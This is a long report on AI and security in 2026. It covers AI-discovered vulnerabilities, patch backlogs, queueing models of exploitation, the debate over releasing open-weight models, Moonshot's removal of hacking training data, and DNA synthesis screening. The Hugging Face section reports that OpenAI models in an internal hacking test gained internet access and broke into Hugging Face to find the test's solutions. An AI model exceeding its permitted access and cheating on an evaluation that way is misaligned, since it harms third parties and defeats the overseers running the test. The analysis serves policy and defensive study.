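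Attackers can use this period because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and quickly build an attack on systems that still run the old one. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printing. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents and first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours, so a weekly maintenance window is far too slow to stop such an attack. The campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

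### How often AI-written patches fail

If AI could write reliable patches, maintainers would have less to do for each flaw. Researchers at Off-by-1 Labs, part of the password company 1Password, tested AI-written patches for real flaws in a study called FLAWED. About half of the patches didn't work, including some that looked like fixes, according to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with the head of the lab.

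The researchers chose six severe flaws in open-source software. All were less than two months old when the study began in May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Older flaws would have made the models look better than they are, because a model may remember the fix. But six flaws are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the researchers chose flaws serious enough that a defender would want to fix them quickly. The rate could be quite different for routine bugs or newer models.

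A patch can fail by blocking the reported attack but leaving another way to reach the same flaw. This is worse than an obvious failure because the maintainer closes the report and users believe they are safe. If half of all AI patches failed, a maintainer would have to examine 100 to release 50 good ones, and examining a patch carefully can take as long as writing it. TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every patch in the code scans it announced in August 2026.

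Companies have nevertheless used AI to repair many flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Neither number shows how many of the repairs would pass a test like FLAWED.

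### The repair effort from April to November 2026

Repair was not always easy, even for companies that owned the code. In mid-May, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss the flaws that Mythos Preview was finding in the company's products. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes the company as struggling to fix them fast enough. On its regular patch day in July, Microsoft released fixes for a record 622 flaws. Every organization that runs Microsoft's software then had to decide which of these patches to install and when.

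The number of published vulnerabilities also doubled. Researchers and vendors give each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) examined the increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives its monthly totals as 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. On November 13, the year's total passed 100,000 by the count of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI website, cites a second count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

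Josh Bressers, who works at VulnCheck and conducted the two interviews above, attributes most of the flood of new CVEs to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, so other researchers and companies found most of the new flaws.

In October, critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, set off a worldwide rush to patch. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that links the outages to hurried patching, but it presents the link only as a suggestion, and a patch may not have caused every outage. If the link is right, installing patches has itself become a source of harm, and organizations have a good reason to test for longer even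 as attackers get faster. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to handle the extra work.

### What the Glasswing ledger counts

Anthropic publishes a running count and a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity used the ledger to argue that repair had almost stopped. By his count, the ledger contained 37,966 findings on November 2, and only 217 were marked fixed. Since September 8, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

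These numbers match Anthropic's, but Anthropic (2026) also gives the stages in between.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
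| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainer | 629 |

The 37,966 findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anybody has checked them. Maintainers had been told about only 5,087 of them and had patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but that denominator includes candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they don't know about.

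The number of findings marked fixed understates how many flaws have been repaired. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 629 findings have been patched, but only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the public ledger. The 629 include every patch that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. VulnCheck's research also suggests a higher total, since Garrity traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. A CVE is a notice and doesn't prove that a patch exists, but some maintainers also release fixes without publishing any notice. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products.

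Garrity also misread the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic uses "duplicate" when two of its own entries describe the same bug. VulnCheck and Anthropic have opposing commercial interests in the comparison. VulnCheck sells vulnerability intelligence and ended the article with an advertisement for its products, while Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws.

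Repair is falling behind even by Anthropic's more favorable count. By May 22, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), and maintainers had patched 97 of them (ThreatCluster, *Anthropic Discloses 1,596 Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, 2026). Between then and November 2, Anthropic reported about 149 vulnerabilities a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

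Some of those 4,458 reports are wrong, because Anthropic sent most of its reports without an outside review. Since October, maintainers have been able to request a scan and check the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic's figure of 94% true positives covers only the 17% of findings that security firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix.

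KIberblick scans software on a much smaller scale and checks each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. These projects and flaws may have been easier to handle than Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests that many maintainers can keep up with a moderate number of well-checked reports.

### How many flaws lead to attacks

A backlog of unrepaired flaws does less damage if attackers ignore most of them. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two of them. One was a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let anybody read a site's database without logging in. Hendrix and Faler also cite an October analysis by Cisco Talos, a security research group, titled "Discovery ≠ Exploitation".

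VulnCheck's figures for all CVEs support that distinction. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to KIberblick. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442. The actual number may be lower because maintainers learned of the flaws privately and could fix them before attackers knew about them, as Glasswing intended. Some of the flaws are also too recent for attackers to have used them much.

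But a stable share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, about 670 of the 48,150 CVEs of 2025 would be exploited, and about 1,400 of 100,000. Google's count of exploited flaws is far smaller but also rising, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on flaws that vendors didn't know about. Kovacs (2026) adds that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine.

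Practitioners disagree about what comes next. In early November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Days later, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was only months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

### Why a backlog grows

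Several papers from 2026 study this problem with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In these models, flaws join a queue as they are found, and a team with limited capacity repairs them. In Faghani's model, the backlog grows whenever flaws that need fixing arrive faster than the team can repair them. The arrival rate depends on how many undiscovered flaws the software contains, what share of them people would normally find in a given time, and how much AI speeds up the search.

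Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Researchers normally find 1% of them a month, and the program's developers can repair 30 a month. Without AI, researchers find 10 flaws in the first month, and the developers easily keep up. If AI triples the rate of discovery, researchers find 30 that month, which is the most the developers can repair. If AI makes discovery eight times as fast, researchers find 80, and 50 of them have to wait.

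This flood shrinks as the old flaws run out. In the long run, the number of flaws that researchers find each month depends on how many new ones developers introduce. If developers introduce 20 a month, the team eventually works through its backlog, and Torvalds's observation would fit that case. If they introduce 40, perhaps because AI also helps them write more code, the backlog keeps growing. We can't tell which case applies from the total number of CVEs, because it combines old and new flaws.

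Faghani adds that overload makes reports harder to sort, so a dangerous flaw may wait behind trivial ones. Dividing a network into segments can help in the meantime, because an attacker who gets into one system can't easily reach the others. In a simulation with discovery eight times as fast and a few heavily connected systems, doubling the repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, segmentation alone gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. The paper's abstract states that segmentation can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these results faster repair lowered the risk score more.

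Cosandal and colleagues include the attackers in their model. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, until the defender has found the flaw and patched it. They then calculate how many times attackers exploit an average flaw before the patch is complete. The answer depends mainly on three rates:

- *d*, the rate at which the defender discovers an existing flaw.
- *p*, the rate at which the defender can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.
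- *k*, the growth rate of the group of attackers using a flaw.

If both *d* and *p* are greater than *k*, the expected number of exploits per flaw is

*D* = (*em* / *k*) × [(*g* − 1) / *k* − 1/*p* − 1/*d*], where *g* = *dp* / [(*p* − *k*)(*d* − *k*)].

Here *e* is the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and moves on, and *m* is the rate at which attackers turn up independently of one another. In the paper's example, *e* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.4. The defender can patch one flaw per unit of time while 0.8 new ones appear, so *p* is 0.20. With *d* at 0.25 and *k* at 0.15, *g* is 10. *D* is then (0.1 / 0.15) × (60 − 5 − 4), or 34 exploits per flaw.

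Now suppose that AI doubles the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws, and also doubles the rates at which a flaw attracts attackers. Patching capacity rises to 2 while new flaws still appear at 0.8, so *p* rises to 1.20. But the discovery rate *d* rises only to 0.50, while the rate at which attackers multiply, *k*, rises to 0.55. Because *k* now exceeds *d*, the average number of exploits has no upper limit. Most flaws still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay hidden for a long time attract enough to keep pushing the average up.

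The table shows this result and the baseline, along with three other cases calculated from the same formula.

| Case | *d* | *p* | *k* | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 16 |
| Patching twice as fast | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Discovery, patching and attacks twice as fast | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.55 | No limit |
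| Patching and attacks twice as fast, discovery three times | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 3 |

In the baseline, patching is the slowest part of the defense, so doubling its speed helps much more than doubling the speed of discovery. Once patching is fast, discovery becomes the bottleneck. The bottleneck can also shift between steps of the remediation process. If AI writes patches twice as fast but a hospital still installs them once a month, finished patches go uninstalled until the next monthly round.

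The example uses invented rates, so we can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect in 2026. It also assumes that defenders patch flaws in the order they find them, while real teams try to fix the dangerous ones first. The unlimited average depends on attackers attracting more attackers indefinitely. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and there the average stays finite.

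Real repair times contain many more long delays than this model assumes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) examined over 4,400 flaws found between 2016 and 2024 in 260 open-source projects. Very long repair times were common enough that an average, such as Anthropic's two weeks, is a poor guide to the flaws that stay open longest. An attacker with an open-weight model can keep searching for those flaws, so an estimate of how easily software can be defended has to include the slowest repairs as well as the typical ones.

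## Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Software owners, like attackers, can use open-weight models to search for flaws in their software, and supporters of open release argue that the owners gain more. If they are right, publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking could make computer systems safer overall, and the marginal risk in that area would be negative. The evidence shows that open models help defenders who have the staff and computers to use them, but nobody has measured whether this help outweighs what attackers gain.

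### The case for giving everyone the model

Suppose a regional bank wants to find the flaws in a 20-year-old payment program. The bank has the source code, settings and records of past failures, and it can test a copy until it breaks. A criminal on the internet can examine the program only from the outside. If both use the same AI model, the bank should find more flaws than the criminal, and it can repair them.

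Open weights add to this advantage. The bank runs the model itself, so its list of unrepaired flaws stays private. Its programmers can retrain the model on the outdated language the payment program uses. They don't need a provider's permission, and no provider can close their account or block a request during an emergency. A well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a closed model, buy access to one through an intermediary, or use a foreign one. In that case, withholding the weights keeps the tool from the bank but not from the criminals.

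Companies that publish weights make similar arguments. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the Chinese developer Z.ai helped produce, lists faster responses to attacks and less dependence on a few closed providers among the benefits of open models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, argues that open weights let more organizations secure their own software, including older systems that few people examine, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

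The argument can fail if the criminals have no comparable model, if the bank already has access to a closed one, or if the bank finds flaws but never repairs them.

### What happened with fuzzers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the marginal-risk framework, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, cite two kinds of automated tools as a historical precedent. Fuzzers test a program with large numbers of unusual inputs, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Both have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free.

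Defenders had the same fuzzers as attackers and used them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Organizations that defend software also paid for most of the development. Fuzzers became a standard part of software security, and no government had to restrict them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that language models continue this long line of tools, which raises the question of whether the models call for exceptional restrictions.

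Fuzzers show that a public bug-finding tool can end up mainly helping defenders. But a fuzzer typically reports only an input that makes a program crash, and turning that crash into a working attack takes skill. Current AI models can write the attack too, so they also help people who lack the skill to exploit a fuzzer's report. We can learn little from the history of fuzzers about how many such people there are.

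Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful. When malware first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they want governments to invest in defense rather than rely on the mere availability of tools.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

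In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Earlier attackers had used AI for separate tasks such as writing phishing emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but here the agents carried out the whole intrusion.

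An AI system that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the attack. To find out what the intruders had done, the staff wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. The staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

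Hugging Face's staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in the log left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun this work with open models when the two companies made contact.

OpenAI knew about the attack because its own models had carried it out. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model as the main driver of the attack. Keeping that model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face, which responded with help from an open model.

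This is strong evidence that a self-hosted model can be useful in an emergency, but it is a single case. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked its requests, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. Hugging Face also has expert staff and powerful computers. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026), far too many for an ordinary office computer. For Kimi K3, a larger open model, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips.

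Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, but it does not present the incident as an argument against safeguards on closed models. Public weights are one way to provide such a model, and Commey suggests two alternatives. A developer could give critical organizations a private copy, or a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, isolated workspaces and a record of everything they do. The emergency mode would solve the refusal problem, but defenders would still have to send their attack data to another company.

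### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Commey's mathematical model makes the argument for openness more precise. It starts from the observation that withholding an AI model delays only people who have no substitute. A substitute is another way to get an equivalent capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or access bought through an intermediary.

Suppose a developer keeps a model closed, and each group outside the company finds a substitute at some random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Commey assumes that λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

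Let *q* be the value of the capability to a group that has it. If the developer publishes the weights, the group has the capability at time *t* for certain. Otherwise the group has it with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The release therefore adds

*q* − *q* × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to the group's expected capability at that time. The table gives the result for Commey's two rates, and for opportunistic attackers who would never find another route.

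| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | Added for defenders (λ = 0.70) | Added for opportunistic attackers (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | *q* |

In this example, the most dangerous people gain the least from a release because they would probably have found a substitute anyway, while defenders gain more because they would have waited longer for one. Developers usually withhold a model to keep it from those dangerous people, but if a state's hackers already have an equivalent, withholding it does not remove their capability and may leave defenders without it.

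This conclusion can be reversed by opportunistic attackers, such as people who would misuse a free download but would never steal a model or pay an intermediary for access. They may each do far less damage than a state agency, but a release gives them almost the full *q*.

Suppose that one unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders use it as it causes when sophisticated attackers do. After one year, the release gives defenders a lead of 0.50*q* − 0.39*q*, or 0.11*q*. If opportunistic attackers together do more than 11% as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers do, they outweigh this lead. This doesn't yet account for the fact that nobody can recall the weights.

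The result also depends on the capability being equally useful to both sides. If it is about 30% more useful to sophisticated attackers, they gain more than defenders after one year. Attackers also gain more if defenders already find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at a rate of 0.2. A release then adds 0.82*q* for attackers after a year and only 0.22*q* for defenders. When a developer gives many defenders access to a closed model, the situation becomes more like this example, which weakens the argument for publishing the weights.

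Commey also compares the overall benefits and harms of four policies. A developer can keep control of the model permanently, give selected defenders early access and release it later, release it immediately with safeguards, or release it immediately with minimal restrictions. Skilled users can remove an open model's safeguards, but Commey assumes the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

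Under Commey's main set of assumptions, early access followed by release does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Immediate release with minimal restrictions does worst. Commey then varied 13 of the inputs in 2,048 combinations and recorded the best policy for each.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
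| Early access for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of values Commey chose to try for each input, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The exercise shows that no policy is best under every plausible set of assumptions.

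### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have an AI model before the public does. In Commey's model, this early access helps only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which a selected defender puts protection in place, and let τ be the length of the window in years. The chance of success in any short interval around time *s* is proportional to two things multiplied together:

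- μ × e^(−μ*s*), the likelihood that the defender finishes at just that time.
- e^(−λ*s*), the chance that attackers still have no substitute.

Adding up all the intervals from the start of the window to its end gives the total:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The second part reduces this chance because the public release sets a deadline.

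Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and λ is 0.95 as before. The fraction is then 2 / 2.95, or 0.68, and the second part is 0.77 for a half-year window, so the chance of success is about 52%. The table shows how this chance changes with the speed of the defenders and the length of the window.

| Average time defenders need | Length of window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
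| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 64% |
| 6 months | No limit | 68% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window or even removing the deadline, because a longer window also gives attackers more time to find a substitute. In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5, and defenders with a half-year window would succeed about 60% of the time.

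The formula covers one typical defender, so a 52% chance does not mean the window protects 52% of the public. Organizations outside the selected group may get no protection. The formula also assumes that the protection works and that no selected defender leaks the model.

Commey chose all these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers don't know how long sophisticated attackers or defenders need to find an adequate substitute, or what finding one costs defenders. They have no good estimate of how long it takes to turn access to a model into working protection. They also don't know how many attackers would depend on a public release, or how much harm those attackers would do. Nobody has measured how much protection a wider group of defenders would add, or how often closed providers block legitimate defensive work. A developer who claims that a release favors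 defenders has to assume values for all of these.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

The bank example assumes that defenders do better when both sides have the same model. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025) tested this in 23 matches between AI teams. Each team had an identical computer with security flaws, one agent to defend it, and another to break into the other team's computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025. The defending agent had its computer's administrator password, while the attacker started with only a network address, so the defender had an advantage similar to the bank's.

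| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It repaired a flaw and all services stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It also had no intruder on its computer | 7 | 15.2% |

Repairs were almost twice as common as break-ins, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a repair isn't successful if it shuts down the bank's payment system. The defending agents often interrupted services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When Balassone and colleagues required every service to stay available, the defenders' advantage disappeared.

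The stricter results don't show that attack and defense are equally easy. With so few teams, attackers' true success rate could be 22 percentage points higher than that of defenders who kept every service available, or 14 points lower. The two rates also measure different tasks. A defender who repairs one flaw may leave another open, and an attacking agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the defense.

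Each match lasted 15 minutes, which probably limited attackers more than defenders, since a full attack takes several steps. Real defenders may have weeks to test a repair, but they also have far more computers to protect. People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

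Current models are much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement may not have helped attackers and defenders equally. The experiment also can't show what changes when a developer publishes weights, because everyone in it used the same closed model. It does show that the answer depends on what counts as a successful defense.

### Defenders who lack staff

Many organizations lack staff who could use a model, and publishing its weights doesn't change that. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. A school with one technician can download an open model for free, but the technician still has to run it, check what it finds and install the fixes.

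The price of the model is a minor part of this problem. Commey cites UK AI Security Institute estimates that running a long simulated network attack in July 2026 cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Even the highest figure is small compared with a security specialist's salary. Low prices also help attackers, who can afford to try many more targets.

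Commey tested how delays after a release affect the result. Both sides receive the weights on the same day, but each needs time to start using them. Under the main assumptions, immediate release with safeguards does better than a defender-first window only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Organizations without security staff are unlikely to do so.

Such organizations can still benefit from other people's work. A security company or a volunteer might use an open model to repair a program that thousands of schools depend on. Commey's model includes this effect because independent defenders know different programs, languages and local systems. Immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 27% of combinations when the assumed benefit of broad participation was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 60% when it was in the highest quarter.

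The size of this benefit in practice is uncertain, and the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws suggests that more searching does not automatically lead to more repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want both investment in AI-assisted security testing for poorly defended institutions and rewards for people who report flaws in products outside the technology industry.

### Removing hacking material from an open model

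A developer can also try to keep an open model useful for defense while making it worse at attack. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for by November 4. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

Moonshot noticed that this additional training steadily improved the model's ability to exploit flaws, though the company had not set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the ability came from security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding exercises.

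The company then compared the released model with a version that still had the security material. In its test, an AI agent receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to make the program run code that the agent chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for both versions and two other open models.

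| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still exploited more than twice as many flaws as its predecessor. This suggests that much of the model's skill at exploiting flaws comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary coding.

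Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The removal made the difference on this test, because the released model scores below DeepSeek's open model and the full version would have scored above it. But if every developer stays just behind the best available model, publicly available capability can still rise quickly.

The test also covers only one part of an attack. In July, the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it initial access to a simulated company network built to be vulnerable, and it completed the 32-step attack in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed.

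The removal also hurts defenders, who use working attacks to confirm suspected flaws. A bank that uses the released model will confirm fewer flaws in its own systems. Moonshot's test measures only attacks, so it can't show how much worse the model became at writing patches or analyzing an intrusion.

Anyone with enough expertise and computing power, such as a state agency or a large security company, can also train the model further on security material. The removal therefore mainly affects people who use the model as it comes, including both opportunistic attackers and small defenders. Safeguards involve the same trade-off in Commey's model, where they are worthwhile if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the defensive work they hinder.

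### Defensive uses in biology and imagery

Software owners benefit from AI that finds flaws because they can act on the same information as an attacker. Defenders in biology often can't, since knowing how to make a virus does not give them a vaccine.

AI still has defensive uses in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest using it to assess which new compounds are most dangerous. They also suggest that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find gaps in existing controls. But these tasks involve fairly few specialists, and a developer could give them access without publishing the weights. Other measures that Kapoor and Narayanan propose, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, depend mainly on the companies that handle the orders and materials.

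Physical protection also takes longer to put in place. Under Commey's formula, a half-year window would have a 52% chance of success if defenders needed six months on average, but only 18% if they needed two years. Even without a deadline, the chance in the two-year case would be only 34%.

The argument for openness is weakest for sexual imagery made without consent. If a man uses an open image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague, she has no system to inspect or repair, and a copy of the same generator doesn't help her. A social media company could use open models to train a detector that limits how far such pictures spread. But she would depend on the company to use it, and the picture would already exist.

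## What stands between a model's answer and a biological attack?

A person who gets a correct answer from a language model about how to make a dangerous virus still needs biological material, a working laboratory and the skill to use it. Other people can interfere at each of these points. The most developed check is synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA examine what was ordered and who ordered it. Many companies do this, but American law does not require all of them to. The evidence on skill is somewhat reassuring, though it is based on AI models that are about 18 months old.

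These later barriers matter especially for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Information is one requirement among several

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but argue that a biological attack depends on many other steps, including procuring materials, getting access to specialized equipment and applying tacit know-how. Tacit know-how is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to explain, such as seeing at a glance whether the cells in a dish are healthy. Governments can strengthen defenses at these later steps without restricting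 AI models, which also helps against attackers who never used AI.

The argument can be written as a formula, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do. Expected harm is

*N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm a successful attack does. An attacker has to complete every stage, so *P* is itself a product:

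*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each *p* is the chance of completing one stage, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. The table applies this to three requirements, using invented numbers.

| Hypothetical situation | Has the information | Gets the materials | Has the practical skill | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI supplies information | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |
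| AI supplies information, and screening improves | 80% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI supplies information and also helps at the bench | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.8% |

In the second row, AI raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000, although materials and skill are as hard to come by as before. These later barriers limit the chance to 0.5% even with perfect information, but they don't cancel the increase, which could matter a great deal for a harm as large as a pandemic. To bring the chance back down, defenders would have to make the materials four times as hard to get, as in the third row.

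Kapoor and Narayanan's point is therefore a better argument for low absolute risk than for low marginal risk. A free model may also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up at the start.

An average over all attackers can also mislead. A trained biologist with the skill for one stage probably has it for the next, so Anterola and colleagues want separate estimates for each type of attacker. They don't put numbers into the formula for biology because they think there is too little evidence to support a numerical limit on what models may do. Most tests of AI models measure knowledge and planning, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the physical stages near the end, where the potential consequences are greatest.

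### How DNA makers check an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. Screening happens at this step, when a digital design is about to become a physical molecule, and it works the same whether the idea came from a textbook, a closed model or an open one.

Software first compares the order with a large database of known sequences. Some of these are "sequences of concern", mostly because they come from a regulated pathogen or another dangerous organism. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper on the limits of this method, describes the usual rule, under which the software flags an order if its best match is a sequence of concern and can clear the rest.

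Under this rule, the software sometimes flags legitimate research, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. It can also clear a hazardous sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list, which is the more serious error.

The supplier also checks whether customers are who they claim to be and have a plausible reason for the order. Hall compares this with the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A university's vaccine laboratory may well need part of a pathogen's genome, while a newly registered company with no laboratory probably doesn't. This check can help where the software fails, because it doesn't depend on the sequence being on a list. But a criminal with a respectable job may pass it, so suppliers need to check both the customer and the sequence.

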